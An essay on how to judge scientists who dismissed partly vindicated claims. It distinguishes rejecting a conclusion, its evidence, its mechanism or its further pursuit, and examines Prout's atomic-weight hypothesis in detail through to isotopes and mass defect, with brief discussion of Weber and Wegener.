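# Right conclusions from wrong evidence: Prout, Weber, Wegener and how to judge those who dismissed them

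## What exactly is rejected when a claim is dismissed

Scientists sometimes reject a claim that later research partly confirms using evidence its author did not have. Philosophers and historians of science study such cases because they bear on how to treat an unpopular claim when the argument for it looks poor. Well-known examples are Prout in chemistry, Weber in physics and Wegener in geology.

In 1815 the English chemist William Prout proposed that the atomic weight of every element is a whole-number multiple of hydrogen's. Better measurements later contradicted him for chlorine and several other elements. In the twentieth century physicists found that many elements are mixtures of isotopes, atoms of the same element with different masses, and that the mass of each isotope is close to a whole number.

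Around 1970 the American physicist Joseph Weber reported that large aluminium cylinders had detected gravitational waves, the ripples in spacetime that general relativity predicts. Other physicists with similar detectors found none. In September 2015 the LIGO observatories, which work on a different principle and are far more sensitive, detected such waves.

From 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener argued that the continents move, and most geologists rejected his theory. From the mid-1960s magnetic measurements of the ocean floor persuaded them that continents do move, though the forces Wegener had proposed are not what moves them.

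Experts can dismiss a man who was right without rejecting what he was right about. People often leave out this distinction when they tell the stories of Prout, Weber and Wegener.

### Four things a critic can reject

A dismissal is a decision to reject a claim or to stop examining it. It can fall on any of four objects:

- The conclusion, meaning the general claim about the world that a dissenter argues for, such as "continents move".
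- An evidence claim, meaning the claim that a particular measurement, observation or argument supports the conclusion.
- The mechanism claim, meaning the dissenter's account of what causes the thing claimed.
- Further work on the question. Philosophers of science call such work pursuit: working on a hypothesis because it is worth testing, whether or not one believes it.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* has an example that separates them. A man has heard a forecast of showers for late morning. He hears pattering at the back window, sees dark clouds and drops on the glass, and concludes that it is raining. Then his wife comes in through the front door and tells him that the neighbour is spraying the back of the house with a hose.

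He should now stop treating the drops as a sign of rain, which means rejecting an evidence claim. He shouldn't conclude that the day is dry, because the forecast and the clouds are still evidence of rain. Suppose he had also said that a storm had blown in early from the coast. A weather map showing no such storm would refute that mechanism claim, but it could still be raining from some other cause. Nothing his wife has told him makes it unreasonable to open the back door and look, since that takes only a few seconds.

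In the encyclopedia's telling, the wife is also completely dry when she walks in. Her dry coat is a reason to think that it is not raining, whereas her story about the hose only takes away his reason for thinking that it is. A defeater is anything that removes or weakens a person's justification for a belief. Epistemologists, following John Pollock, call the dry coat a rebutting defeater and the hose story an undercutting one. Christoph Kelp, in *The Nature and Normativity of Defeat*, makes the same point with a surface that looks red under a red lamp. Learning about the lamp leaves the colour of the surface an open question, because a red surface would look the same under that lamp.

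An evidence claim can also fail because a premise is false. A man believes that his computer has a hardware fault because his wife told him that Peter, an expert, thinks so. He then learns that the opinion came from John, who knows little about computers. Trusting an expert would have been reasonable, but the opinion wasn't an expert's. According to the physicist James Trefil in a 2003 opinion piece for the American Physical Society, Wegener's critics used both kinds of objection. Some geologists attacked a premise, arguing that Wegener had misidentified rocks and that what he called glacial deposits were not glacial. Others granted that minerals on two continents matched but replied that identical minerals need not have formed in the same place, which attacks the link between premise and conclusion. Even if sound, neither objection is evidence that the continents stand still.

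Critics sometimes attack the person instead. NASA Earth Observatory's *Alfred Wegener (1880-1930)* calls the reception of his theory "militantly hostile" and describes most of the fiercest attacks as aimed at Wegener himself, an outsider to geology. A dissenter's competence matters when others have to take his observations on trust, so doubts about his competence are doubts about his evidence. His competence has no bearing on observations that anyone can check.

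The mechanism claim can be judged separately from the conclusion. In *The Rationality of Scientific Reasoning in the Context of Pursuit*, Šešelja, Kosolosky and Straßer use the example of smoking and lung cancer, where researchers have to use different criteria to judge whether the correlation holds and whether a theory explaining it deserves work. Refuting one proposed cause doesn't rule out the others. If nobody can think of any cause, that counts somewhat against the conclusion, because real processes usually have causes that somebody can imagine. How much it counts depends on how well researchers in the field understand the relevant forces, and they can overestimate their understanding.

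### When an argument fails

Inferring that a conclusion is false because an argument for it fails is itself a fallacy, which logicians call the argument from fallacy or the bad reasons fallacy. For example, "All cats are animals; Ginger is an animal; therefore Ginger is a cat" is an invalid argument, but Ginger may still be a cat.

Refuting the reasons for a thesis doesn't show that the thesis is false, because a valid argument with a false premise can have a true conclusion or a false one. Even careful writers miss this. *Understanding The Strategy Of Attacking Premises* (2006), a paper on the theory of argument, quotes Schopenhauer's advice on attacking the reasons for an opponent's thesis. If the attack succeeds, Schopenhauer wrote, the "direct refutation shows that the thesis is not true".

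The paper then explains why people attack premises even though doing so doesn't settle whether the conclusion is true. It argues that in conversation, people tend to believe what they hear unless they have a reason not to, which the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid called the principle of credulity. They also ought to believe whatever they can see follows from their other beliefs. A listener who doesn't challenge the reasons for a claim is therefore committed to the claim itself, and can avoid that commitment by challenging one of the reasons.

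This seems right as a defence of the practice, but it justifies less than critics often take it to. A listener who has refuted the argument for a claim is entitled not to believe the claim. But "I do not believe it" can mean either that the listener has no settled view or that they think the claim is false, and refuting the argument justifies only the first. Trefil's verdict on Wegener is ambiguous in the same way. He writes that scientists of the 1930s and 1940s were "quite right to reject continental drift", because the data were weak, rival theories could account for much of them, and nobody had a mechanism. Those are good grounds for rejecting Wegener's evidence claims and for not accepting his conclusion, but much weaker grounds for asserting that continents do not move. Trefil does not discuss whether anyone should have kept working on the question.

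The dissenter's supporters can make the opposite mistake of taking a claim to be true because a critic's argument against it fails. If a critic has wrongly inferred that Ginger is not a cat, it does not follow that she is one.

### Putting numbers on it

The difference between losing a reason to believe something and gaining a reason to disbelieve it shows up clearly in numbers. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a credence of 0.2 corresponds to odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how much more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' theorem, in what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) calls the odds form, connects the three:

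new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose someone has a credence of 0.2 in a dissenter's conclusion, then hears of an experiment with a likelihood ratio of 10. The instrument might, for example, give such a reading 60% of the time if the conclusion were true and 6% of the time if it were false. The odds rise from 0.25 to 2.5. Credence equals the odds divided by one plus the odds, so it is now 2.5/3.5, or about 0.71. The person used to doubt the conclusion and now thinks it more likely than not.

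Now a critic shows that a nearby motor would have produced the reading 60% of the time whether or not the conclusion was true. The likelihood ratio is then 60/60, or 1, so the credence goes back to 0.2. It does not go to zero, because the motor has no bearing on the reasons that supported the 0.2 before the experiment.

Much criticism weakens the evidence without cancelling it. If the motor could explain only some of the reading, the ratio might fall from 10 to 3, and the credence would be about 0.43. To push it below 0.2, the critic needs evidence that is more probable if the conclusion is false (a ratio under 1), such as a failed search that should have succeeded if the conclusion were true.

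Returning to exactly 0.2 assumes that the experiment's collapse is not itself evidence about the conclusion. If an able advocate has spent years looking for the best available evidence, and the best turns out to have come from a motor, one may reasonably suspect that there was nothing better to find. The credence should then end up somewhat below 0.2. How much lower depends on how easily good evidence would have turned up if the conclusion were true.

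The starting probability matters as much as the evidence. The Stanford encyclopedia gives an example with real figures. Of some 275 million Americans alive on 1 January 2000, about 2.4 million died that year, so a person picked at random had a 0.87% chance of being among them. About 57% of those who died were 75 or older, against 5.6% of those who lived. Learning that the person was 75 or older therefore multiplies the odds of death by about ten, but raises the probability only to 8.2%. This evidence is as strong as the experiment in the previous example, but the claim that the person died is still improbable because it was so improbable to start with.

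A dissenter and a critic can agree entirely about the strength of an experiment and still reach opposite conclusions. If they disagree because they started with different credences in the claim, more argument about the instrument will not settle the dispute.

### Rejecting a theory and declining to work on it

A credence of 0.2 is too low for belief, but it can be more than enough to justify an experiment. In 1977, the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory from deciding to pursue it. On his account, as Fischer reports in *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments*, scientists who accept a theory choose it from among its competitors to treat "as if it were true", for instance when they rely on it in some application.

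Scientists sometimes pursue a theory without accepting it. Laurie Anne Whitt, in *Theory Pursuit*, points to the many nineteenth-century chemists who worked to develop John Dalton's atomic theory while telling colleagues that they were reluctant or unwilling to accept it.

Accepting a theory and pursuing it also call for different criteria. According to Šešelja and colleagues, someone deciding whether to accept a theory has to look hard at what it fails to explain. Someone deciding whether to pursue it should care more about its promise, meaning whether it explains things its rivals cannot and whether it comes with a workable programme for gathering more evidence. In their general formula, it is rational for Y to pursue X if and only if pursuing X serves the set of goals Z.

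"Not worth pursuing" is an ambiguous dismissal, because whether a claim is worth pursuing depends on who would pursue it and at what cost. A geologist with one career may sensibly leave continental drift alone, and she can still think that somebody in the field should work on it, partly in case the dominant theory fails. A funder can turn down a search for extraterrestrial intelligence as too expensive without any opinion on whether aliens exist.

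Šešelja and colleagues note that a number of earth scientists found Wegener's theory "not only unacceptable, but not even worthy of pursuit". The second judgement is in one respect more serious. Scientists who withhold belief but keep investigating may discover that they were wrong, whereas a field that stops investigating gives up its main means of finding out. The decision to stop therefore needs its own justification, and the weakness of the dissenter's evidence does not provide one.

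### What counts as partial vindication

Partial vindication occurs when later science accepts part of a dissenter's conclusion on grounds other than the dissenter's. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy has an example that illustrates this, though it uses the case for another purpose. Someone sees widgets on an assembly line that look blue, then discovers that a blue light is shining on them. Later he takes a widget away from the light and finds that it is blue. He is again entitled to his old belief, but the objection to his old reason still holds, because looking at the widgets under a blue light was a worthless test of their colour.

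To say how far a dissenter was vindicated, one has to ask three questions.

Later science may confirm only part of what a dissenter claimed, and vague claims are easy to vindicate because so many later discoveries will fit them. The claim that atoms have some common ingredient was always more likely to survive than a claim about the exact ratios of their weights. Vincenzo Fano and Macchia, in *Robustness and The Rejection of Wegener’s Continental Drift in the Thirties*, describe modern plate tectonics as quite different from Wegener's original theory. Trefil adds that some features of the theory are simply untrue, including a steady rise over time in the average height of the continents. The claim that continents move did survive, and it was a large part of what Wegener cared about, so the extent to which later science confirmed him is a matter of degree.

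A dissenter can easily be credited with a victory over critics who never denied his claim. The man who told the widget-watcher about the blue light never denied that the widgets were blue, so the later discovery doesn't count against him. Nor would the discovery of gravitational waves count against a physicist who expected them to exist and doubted only that Weber's cylinders had detected them. Wegener's opponents are harder to classify. By Trefil's account, the fixed-Earth theories of the time could allow that continents had moved long ago, when the planet was molten, so some critics could accept the jigsaw fit of the coastlines and deny only that the movement had continued.

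Did the dissenter's evidence help to establish the claim? If it provided most of the support, the dissenter was simply vindicated late, and the critics misjudged the evidence. If it provided none, the critics may have judged it correctly even though the conclusion was true. In the earlier arithmetic, the evidence helped if its likelihood ratio was above 1 once scientists understood it properly. A mistaken report can also influence later work without supporting the claim, for example by leading other people to build a better instrument that produces real evidence. That counts in favour of having pursued the question, but it doesn't change the verdict on whether the original evidence supported the conclusion.

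## Prout's hypothesis: a real pattern drawn from adjusted figures

Prout's case is the oldest of the three and the easiest to check, because he printed his arithmetic. He was a physician and an authority on urinary and digestive disease who did chemistry on the side. He published his two papers anonymously in the *Annals of Philosophy* in 1815 and 1816. At the start of the first, he admitted to little confidence in his experimental skill and hoped that someone would verify or refute his conclusions.

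Prout's papers contain two claims. Le Moyne College's *Elements and Atoms*, an annotated collection of historical papers, follows the historian William Brock in calling them the multiples hypothesis and the protyle hypothesis. The multiples hypothesis is that the atomic weight of every element is a whole-number multiple of hydrogen's. The protyle hypothesis is that the other elements are made of hydrogen. Prout was cautious about the second claim, writing in 1816 that one might almost regard hydrogen as the *prōtē hylē*, or first matter, of the ancients.

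If a carbon atom were made of twelve hydrogen atoms, it would weigh twelve times as much as one of them. The protyle hypothesis is therefore a proposed mechanism that would explain the conclusion, the multiples hypothesis. But the multiples hypothesis could be true even if the protyle hypothesis were false, because atomic weights could all share a common unit that had nothing to do with hydrogen.

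Neither idea made Prout a crank. Farrar (1965), in *Nineteenth-Century Speculations on the Complexity of the Chemical Elements*, argues that the search for a single basic matter was not the eccentric movement it is commonly thought to be, and counts many of the century's leading chemists in it. Humphry Davy had suggested in 1812 that the metals might be combinations of hydrogen with some unknown substance. John Dalton, the founder of chemical atomic theory, thought instead that there were many kinds of atom and that no power available to chemists could turn one kind into another.

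### The gas densities

Nobody in 1815 could weigh an atom, so Prout compared gases. If equal volumes of two gases contain equal numbers of particles, and one gas is fourteen times as dense as the other, then its particles are fourteen times as heavy. (He made an exception for oxygen when he counted atoms, but this doesn't affect the comparison of densities.) Other chemists had already measured the densities of several gases relative to air, and Prout cited their figures alongside his own. Giunta (2003), in *Prout's hypothesis*, sets out both lists as a student exercise. Dividing each density by hydrogen's gives the ratios below.

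| Gas | Measured density (air = 1) | Ratio to hydrogen | Prout's density | Ratio to hydrogen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen | 0.073 | 1 | 0.06944 | 1 |
| Nitrogen | 0.969 | 13.3 | 0.9722 | 14 |
| Oxygen | 1.104 | 15.1 | 1.1111 | 16 |
| Chlorine | 2.483 | 34.0 | 2.5 | 36 |

Prout's adjusted figures give whole numbers for all three, but the measured figures give one only for chlorine, and neither Prout nor anyone since has accepted that number.

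He got his densities for oxygen and nitrogen without weighing either gas. Air is about four volumes of nitrogen to one of oxygen, and he assumed that it is a chemical compound of one atom of oxygen, weighing 10 on the scale he used, with two atoms of nitrogen weighing 17.5 each. Oxygen would then make up 10 parts in 45 of the weight of air, or two ninths, while filling a fifth of the volume. Its density relative to air would be five times two ninths, which is 1.1111. The same reasoning gives 0.9722 for nitrogen. But air is a mixture, not a compound, so the calculation had no basis. The ratio of 16 to 14 between the two densities also follows directly from his starting weights of 10 and 17.5, so that part of the answer was fixed in advance.

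His treatment of hydrogen was much better. Hydrogen is so light that a flask full of it weighs hardly more than an empty one, and direct weighings were unreliable. Prout worked from ammonia instead, a denser gas whose density Davy had measured carefully at 0.5902. Three volumes of hydrogen and one of nitrogen combine to make two volumes of ammonia, so if x is the density of hydrogen,

(3x + 0.9722) / 2 = 0.5902

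and x is 0.0694. The measured value in the table was about 5% too high, and Prout's is within half a per cent of the modern one. The Belgian chemist Jean Servais Stas, who later did more than anyone to refute the hypothesis, credited Prout with getting hydrogen's density right forty years before anyone measured it accurately.

Prout's method was good, but small changes in the inputs could change the results a lot. If he had kept the measured density of nitrogen, 0.969, which differs from his own figure by a third of one per cent, the ammonia equation would have given a density of 0.0705 for hydrogen. The ratios to hydrogen would then have been 13.8 for nitrogen, 15.7 for oxygen and 35.2 for chlorine. Modern atomic weights also give 35.2 for chlorine.

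Prout's least defensible step was his adjustment for chlorine. He started from Davy's density for muriatic acid gas (hydrogen chloride), 1.278. He believed the measured densities of oxygen and nitrogen were too low, and because the experimenters had worked in a similar manner, he assumed Davy's figure was too low by the same proportion and raised it to 1.2845. Since the gas is half hydrogen and half chlorine by volume, this gave chlorine a density of 2.5, exactly 36 times that of hydrogen. Le Moyne College calls his grounds for the adjustment insufficient. A vague similarity of method doesn't justify changing other people's measurements, and the supposed errors in oxygen and nitrogen came from his mistaken theory of air.

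For elements that are not gases, he worked from the proportions in which they combine. Sometimes he chose a convenient figure. He wrote that he assumed the carbon atom to weigh 7.5, a figure not based on any experiment. Hydrogen weighs 1.25 on that scale, so this made carbon exactly 6 times as heavy. (Many chemists in the first half of the century put carbon at 6 and oxygen at 8, half the modern values.) For calcium, he rounded an analysis of 25.1 to 25, which is 20 times hydrogen, and passed over another that gave 25.4. For phosphorus, he adopted 17.5 but admitted in a footnote that some of his own experiments had given nearly 20, a difference of about two hydrogen atoms.

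Prout's main table shows how much the rounding mattered, because he printed other chemists' results next to his own. Berzelius's figure for chlorine was 44.1, which is 35.3 times hydrogen, and Prout replaced it with 45, or 36 times. The figures for sodium and potassium were 29.1 and 49.1, which are 23.3 and 39.3 times hydrogen, and he moved them to 24 and 40 times. The modern atomic weights are very close to 23 and 39, so he picked the wrong whole number for both.

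Prout's own measurement of how iodine combines with zinc is within 0.2% of the accepted value, so he wasn't a careless analyst. But an error of 1%, normal at the time, was too large to show whether atomic weights were whole multiples of hydrogen's. If one of his measurements on potassium had been out by 1%, potassium could have weighed anything from 39 to 41 times as much as hydrogen. For an element a hundred times as heavy as hydrogen, a 1% error equals the weight of a whole hydrogen atom, so some whole number always falls within the margin of error. Le Moyne College's *Prout's hypothesis* notes that the uncertainty in the density of chlorine was about half the density of hydrogen, which left no basis for saying whether one was a multiple of the other.

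Figures like Prout's were therefore about as likely to appear if his hypothesis was false as if it was true. A chemist who read the paper in 1815 had little reason to become more or less confident in the hypothesis, but he did have a reason to make better measurements.

### From Thomson to Stas

Thomas Thomson, the editor of the *Annals* and a friend of Prout's, was among the first to try. In 1825 he published two volumes of analyses that supported the multiples hypothesis. Jöns Jacob Berzelius of Sweden, the foremost analytical chemist of the time, thought the work so bad that the kindest thing Thomson's contemporaries could do was "to forget that it was ever published". According to Farrar, Thomson replied that he had assumed chemists would consider him capable of doing the analysis properly, whatever his book described. Berzelius seems to have later regretted his tone, but he was right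 to object to Thomson's evidence.

Berzelius also rejected the conclusion. He spent much of his life measuring atomic weights and held to the end that there is no simple relation between them. Stas wrote in *Researches on the Mutual Relations of Atomic Weights* (1860) that chemists in England had at first accepted the hypothesis almost universally, largely because of Thomson, while those in France and Germany had followed Berzelius. English opinion began to shift in the 1830s. The British Association for the Advancement of Science asked Professor Turner to carry out a series of analyses, and in 1833 he concluded that the hypothesis was not exact. Penny, in Glasgow, came to the same view in 1839.

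Other results supported Prout's hypothesis. In 1839 and 1840 Stas and his teacher Jean-Baptiste Dumas burned carbon and found an atomic weight that agreed with it entirely. Dumas's work on the composition of water, published in 1843, also fitted.

Chlorine did not fit the whole-number pattern. Charles Marignac of Geneva, an analyst whom even Berzelius praised, measured its atomic weight in 1842 and 1843 and found it about halfway between two whole numbers. He thought his figures for silver, potassium, bromine, iodine and nitrogen were close enough to whole numbers, given the difficulty of the work, and proposed that the principle was right but the unit was half a hydrogen atom. At the end of the 1850s Dumas allowed multiples of a quarter.

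Each reduction made the hypothesis harder to refute. With a unit of 1, an atomic weight chosen at random lies on average 0.25 from the nearest permitted value, and with a unit of a quarter, about 0.06. To show that an atomic weight near 100 is not a multiple of a quarter, an analyst has to be accurate to about one part in a thousand. The philosopher Imre Lakatos later made famous the question of whether chemists were entitled to save the hypothesis in this way.

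Stas had that accuracy, or close to it. He says that he began with almost absolute confidence in Prout's principle. He determined the same atomic weight by several routes, working out silver, for instance, once from carbon and again from chlorine. If the principle held, every route should have led to a permitted value. For years the results conflicted. His values for lead, silver, sodium and calcium agreed with Prout when he calculated them from carbon, but his values for lead from nitrogen or sulphur, silver from nitrogen or chlorine, and potassium from oxygen or chlorine did not. He repeated the work, found errors in some of the methods, and in 1860 published results for seven elements, concluding that Prout's law, with all of Dumas's modifications, was "nothing but an illusion".

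Stas had also noticed a discrepancy in the weight of hydrogen. Ammonium is nitrogen plus four hydrogen atoms, so his figures for the two, 18.06 and 14.04, should have differed by 4, but they differed by 4.02. He suspected that the accepted weight of hydrogen was wrong by about one part in two hundred, which would mean that Prout's unit fit the other elements much less well than people had thought.

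Stas concluded that the atomic weights chemists measure have no common divisor. His experiments supported this strongly, and it is still true. He also concluded that the elements are distinct entities with no simple relation by weight to one another. This does not follow, because he had tested only for exact multiples, and numbers that are not exact multiples of a common unit can still be related in some less direct way.

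In his 1860 reply to Stas, Marignac suggested that the protyle hypothesis could survive the failure of the multiples hypothesis if mass were not strictly conserved when the parts of an atom came together. He had no evidence for this. He also suggested that the compounds Stas had used might vary in composition, but had to admit that any variation was too small to matter.

### Chemists keep Dalton and drop Prout

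The evidence against Prout depended on Dalton's premise that all atoms of one element have the same weight. This is an auxiliary assumption, one needed in addition to a hypothesis to draw a testable prediction from it. Prout's hypothesis is about atoms, but chemists weighed samples containing enormous numbers of them. If chlorine atoms are all alike, a fractional atomic weight means that each atom has a fractional weight. But if chlorine is a mixture of lighter and heavier atoms, every atom could have a whole-number weight and the average could still be a fraction.

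Francis Aston, the Cambridge physicist who eventually settled the matter, thought it almost inconceivable that nobody at the time had considered that an element might be a mixture of atoms of different weights. In *Isotopes*, Aston (1922) called the decision to keep Dalton and abandon Prout "as wise in principle as it was wrong in fact". The mixture idea went against common sense, because it required atoms of different weights to behave identically, and it was hopeless as a working hypothesis, because chemical methods could not test it. Dalton's assumption was definite, and chemists could build on it.

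This seems a fair defence of the working practice. Aston was more critical of the arguments chemists later used to dismiss the alternative, that chlorine was a mixture of atoms with different weights. They pointed out that chlorine always combines in the same proportions and that diffusion, in which lighter particles spread faster than heavy ones, had never split it. Those observations would have been evidence against a mixture only if chemists had been able to separate one. Separating atoms turned out to be extremely difficult, even when their weights differ by as much as 10%.

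### Too regular to be an accident

Some chemists still saw a pattern in the atomic weights. The American chemist F. W. Clarke recalculated them in 1882 from the whole published record. He wrote that he had started with a strong prejudice against Prout's hypothesis but that the facts had forced him to consider it respectfully. Gustavus Hinrichs, a chemistry professor in St. Louis, went further in *The Absolute Atomic Weights of the Chemical Elements* (Hinrichs, 1901), presenting the century's analyses as a demonstration of the unity of matter.

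In the same year the physicist Robert Strutt, Lord Rayleigh's son, calculated in *On the tendency of the atomic weights to approximate to whole numbers* (1901) that the atomic weights had about a one in a thousand chance of falling so close to whole numbers by accident.

Aston's 1922 table of atomic weights can illustrate such a calculation. It has fourteen elements from beryllium to potassium, not counting oxygen, whose weight is 16 by definition. Six of them are within 0.06 of a whole number: carbon at 12.00, nitrogen at 14.01, fluorine at 19.00, sodium at 23.00, phosphorus at 31.04 and sulphur at 32.06. Chlorine, at 35.46, is almost halfway between two whole numbers. If atomic weights had nothing to do with whole numbers, they would lie on average 0.25 from the nearest one, and the fourteen distances would add up to about 3.5. They add up to 1.81. If the fractions were random, the probability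 of a total that low or lower would be about 1 in 1,500.

That makes accident a poor explanation, but Prout's hypothesis is a poor one too. If both it and Dalton's assumption were exactly true, a value of 35.46 for chlorine would be almost impossible. Stas had shown that the atomic weights were not exact multiples, and Strutt's calculation was strong evidence that they were still related to whole numbers in some way. An explanation had to account for why most of the weights were close to whole numbers and a few were far from them.

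### Atoms of one element with different weights

William Crookes had already proposed the right kind of answer, that an atomic weight might be an average. In 1886 he told the British Association that calcium's atomic weight of 40 might mean that most calcium atoms weighed 40, some 39 or 41, and a few 38 or 42. Paul Schützenberger had raised a similar doubt before him. In an 1897 lecture that Aston later quoted in *Isotopes and Atomic Weights*, William Ramsay called attempts to fit the atomic weights to a formula futile, then mentioned the idea as not inconceivable.

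Crookes then looked for evidence by splitting the rare earth yttria into fractions. These behaved almost identically in chemical reactions but glowed with different spectra, and he took them for varieties of a single element. Better chemistry showed that the fractions contained several different elements, and chemists abandoned his theory. Its central idea turned out to be true about twenty-five years later, so Crookes is as good an example as Prout of someone who was right on bad evidence.

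The good evidence came from radioactivity, which nobody was studying to learn about atomic weights. In 1906 Bertram Boltwood at Yale discovered a radioactive element that he called ionium, and found that no chemical process could separate it from thorium once the two were mixed. Other chemists tried for years and failed. After more such pairs turned up, Frederick Soddy brought the cases together in 1910 and concluded that even an ordinary, chemically pure element could still be a mixture of atoms of different weights, which would explain the lack of simple numerical relations among atomic weights.

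By 1913 Soddy and others had a rule for predicting which substances would be inseparable. An atom that emits an alpha particle loses 4 units of weight and moves two places back in the periodic table. An atom that emits a beta particle moves one place forward and loses almost no weight. One alpha and two beta emissions therefore return an atom to its original place, 4 units lighter. In a review reprinted in Le Moyne College's *Elements and Atoms*, Soddy called atoms that share a place isotopes, from the Greek for "same place". He later said they have "identical outsides but different insides".

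Chemists who measured atomic weights could test the rule on lead. Radium weighs 226 and loses five alpha particles on its way to becoming lead, so lead from uranium ores, where radium forms, should weigh 206. Thorium weighs 232 and loses six, so lead from thorium ores should weigh 208. Ordinary lead weighs 207.2. T. W. Richards of Harvard, the leading American authority on atomic weights, measured a pure sample from a Norwegian uranium mineral and got 206.08. Otto Hönigschmid in Vienna got 207.9 for lead from a Norwegian thorium mineral. Aston pointed out that these specialists had the most reason to doubt the theory. Their results directly contradicted Dalton's assumption that all atoms of an element weigh the same, since both samples were pure lead.

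This left open whether non-radioactive elements were mixtures too. J. J. Thomson in Cambridge had been deflecting beams of charged atoms with electric and magnetic fields, which bend light atoms more than heavy ones. In 1912 neon gave two traces, at about 20 and 22, although its accepted atomic weight was 20.2. Aston, then Thomson's assistant, tried to separate the two by diffusion, and after thousands of operations the lightest and heaviest portions differed in density by 0.7%. At first he thought he had found a new element. Hughes (2009), in *Making isotopes matter*, reports that Aston and Thomson called it "meta-neon", apparently after an element predicted by two theosophists in a book called *Occult Chemistry*. It was Soddy who connected the neon result with isotopes.

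After the First World War, Aston built an instrument accurate enough to tell an atomic mass of 20 from one of 20.2. In his mass spectrograph, two narrow slits cut a beam of charged atoms into a thin ribbon. An electric field bends the ribbon and spreads it out, and a magnetic field then bends it back the other way. With the right geometry, atoms of the same mass and charge land on a single line of a photographic plate, even if they were moving at different speeds. Aston measured the masses to about one part in a thousand by comparing these lines with those from carbon, oxygen and their compounds. Squires explains in *Francis Aston and the mass spectrograph* that this was new because the instrument gave the masses of the individual kinds of atom, while chemical methods give an average over a huge number of atoms.

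Aston found neon lines at 20.00 and 22.00, and nine atoms of the first to one of the second average 20.2. Chlorine gave strong lines at 35, 36, 37 and 38, and those at 36 and 38 came from chlorine joined to a hydrogen atom. He found no trace of a line at 35.46, the weight that had caused Prout's followers so much trouble, because no chlorine atom has that weight. It is the average of 77 atoms of weight 35 and 23 of weight 37, and the modern figure of 35.45 is also an average of the two kinds.

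After measuring eighteen elements, he concluded that, on a scale where oxygen is 16, every atom except hydrogen has a whole-number weight, within the accuracy of his measurements. This whole-number rule explains Strutt's pattern and its exceptions. Fluorine, sodium, phosphorus and iodine each have one kind of atom, so their atomic weights are nearly whole. Chlorine and neon are mixtures of atoms with different weights, so their atomic weights are averages and need not be close to whole numbers.

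An element's atomic weight can be close to a whole number even if none of its atoms have that weight. Bromine's is 79.92, close enough to 80 that a follower of Prout would have counted it as a success. Aston expected a single line at 80 in bromine's mass spectrum, but he found two of about equal strength, at 79 and 81, and none at 80.

### What stayed false

Prout's unit was hydrogen, the exception to the whole-number rule. A hydrogen atom weighs 1.008 on the oxygen scale, so Aston's whole numbers are multiples of a slightly lighter unit. Measured in hydrogen atoms, as Prout proposed, oxygen weighs 15.87 and the lighter kind of chlorine atom weighs 34.7. Prout's hypothesis of whole multiples therefore fails even for single isotopes, where no averaging of different atoms is involved. Stas had found a real sign of this when he measured the difference between the weights of ammonium and nitrogen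 as 4.02 rather than 4. Four hydrogen atoms weigh 4.03 on the oxygen scale.

The reason is that the mass of an atom is less than the mass of its parts. Four hydrogen atoms weigh 4.032, but a helium atom, which contains the equivalent of four, weighs 4.00, about 0.8% less. Aston attributed the loss to the close packing of electric charges in the nucleus, the small dense core of the atom. Physicists now explain it by the energy that particles release when they bind together. By Einstein's equation E = mc², the bound system has correspondingly less mass. Marignac's guess that mass might not add up inside atoms was correct, and it too had no evidence behind it at the time.

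The protyle hypothesis fared better, though Prout seemed to deserve more credit for it in 1925 than he does now. In 1922 physicists thought that the nucleus contained only protons, which are hydrogen nuclei, and electrons. A neutral atom would then contain the same particles as some whole number of hydrogen atoms. Aston described the idea that such atoms should weigh whole multiples of hydrogen as Prout's theory "in the language of modern physics", and said it was false only because of the missing mass. In 1932 James Chadwick discovered the neutron, an uncharged particle slightly heavier than the proton. The nucleus of the lighter chlorine atom has 17 protons and 18 neutrons, so more than half of its particles are not hydrogen nuclei.

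### How far Prout was vindicated

Prout claimed that atomic weights are multiples of hydrogen's and that the other elements are made of hydrogen. Neither claim is true, but the second came closer, as one would expect, because it was vaguer. Later physicists found that atoms contain a small number of common building blocks of nearly equal mass, one of which is the hydrogen nucleus. They also found that the weights of individual isotopes are close to whole numbers. Prout could not have claimed this, since he did not know that atoms of the same element can have different weights.

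Most of what Prout's critics rejected was false. Berzelius was right about Thomson's analyses, and he and Stas were right that the measured atomic weights have no common divisor. Aston's work did not require anyone to withdraw a measurement. The critics' mistake was to say that there was no simple relation at all. Stas presented this as a conclusion from experiment, but his experiments had excluded only one kind of relation. Dalton made a more serious error in holding that the atoms of different elements share no common material. Prout was closer to the truth on that point, although chemists were right to prefer working with Dalton's theory.

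Prout's gas densities did nothing to establish what turned out to be true. No argument for isotopes, the proton or the neutron uses them, and accurate values for chlorine later contradicted his. The near-whole atomic weights in later, better tables were evidence that some rule was at work, but those tables came largely from people trying to find out whether he was wrong. The link between Prout and isotopes is also partly hindsight. Hughes argues that Aston, in his 1922 book, gave isotopes a history that begins with Prout, whereas their discovery came out of radiochemistry and experiments on electrical discharges in gases.

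Prout also had a large influence. Thomson, Marignac and Stas all measured atomic weights to test his hypothesis, and so did Lord Rayleigh at the end of the century. Rayleigh tested whether oxygen is exactly 16 times as dense as hydrogen and found a ratio of 15.88, which differed from 16 by more than his margin of error. He then weighed nitrogen and found that nitrogen from the air was slightly denser than nitrogen from chemical compounds. This difference led to the discovery of argon, a then unknown gas that makes up nearly 1% of the atmosphere.

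## Chlorine and the question of what to blame

Stas correctly measured chlorine's atomic weight as about 35.5, but this was an average over two kinds of atom, and he took it as evidence against a claim about single atoms.

The French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem described the general difficulty, which philosophers call the Duhem problem or the Duhem-Quine problem. No hypothesis predicts a measurement on its own. To get from "every atom weighs a whole number of hydrogen atoms" to "this flask of chlorine will give a whole number", a chemist also has to assume that the chlorine is pure, that the weighings are accurate, and that the average weight of the atoms in the flask is the weight of each one. If the prediction fails, there is an error in the hypothesis or in at least one of these auxiliary assumptions, "but where this error lies is just what it does not tell us", as Duhem wrote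 of the experiment (quoted in Mayo 1996, *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*). A physicist who blames the hypothesis is assuming that everything else is correct, and his conclusion is only as good as his confidence in those assumptions.

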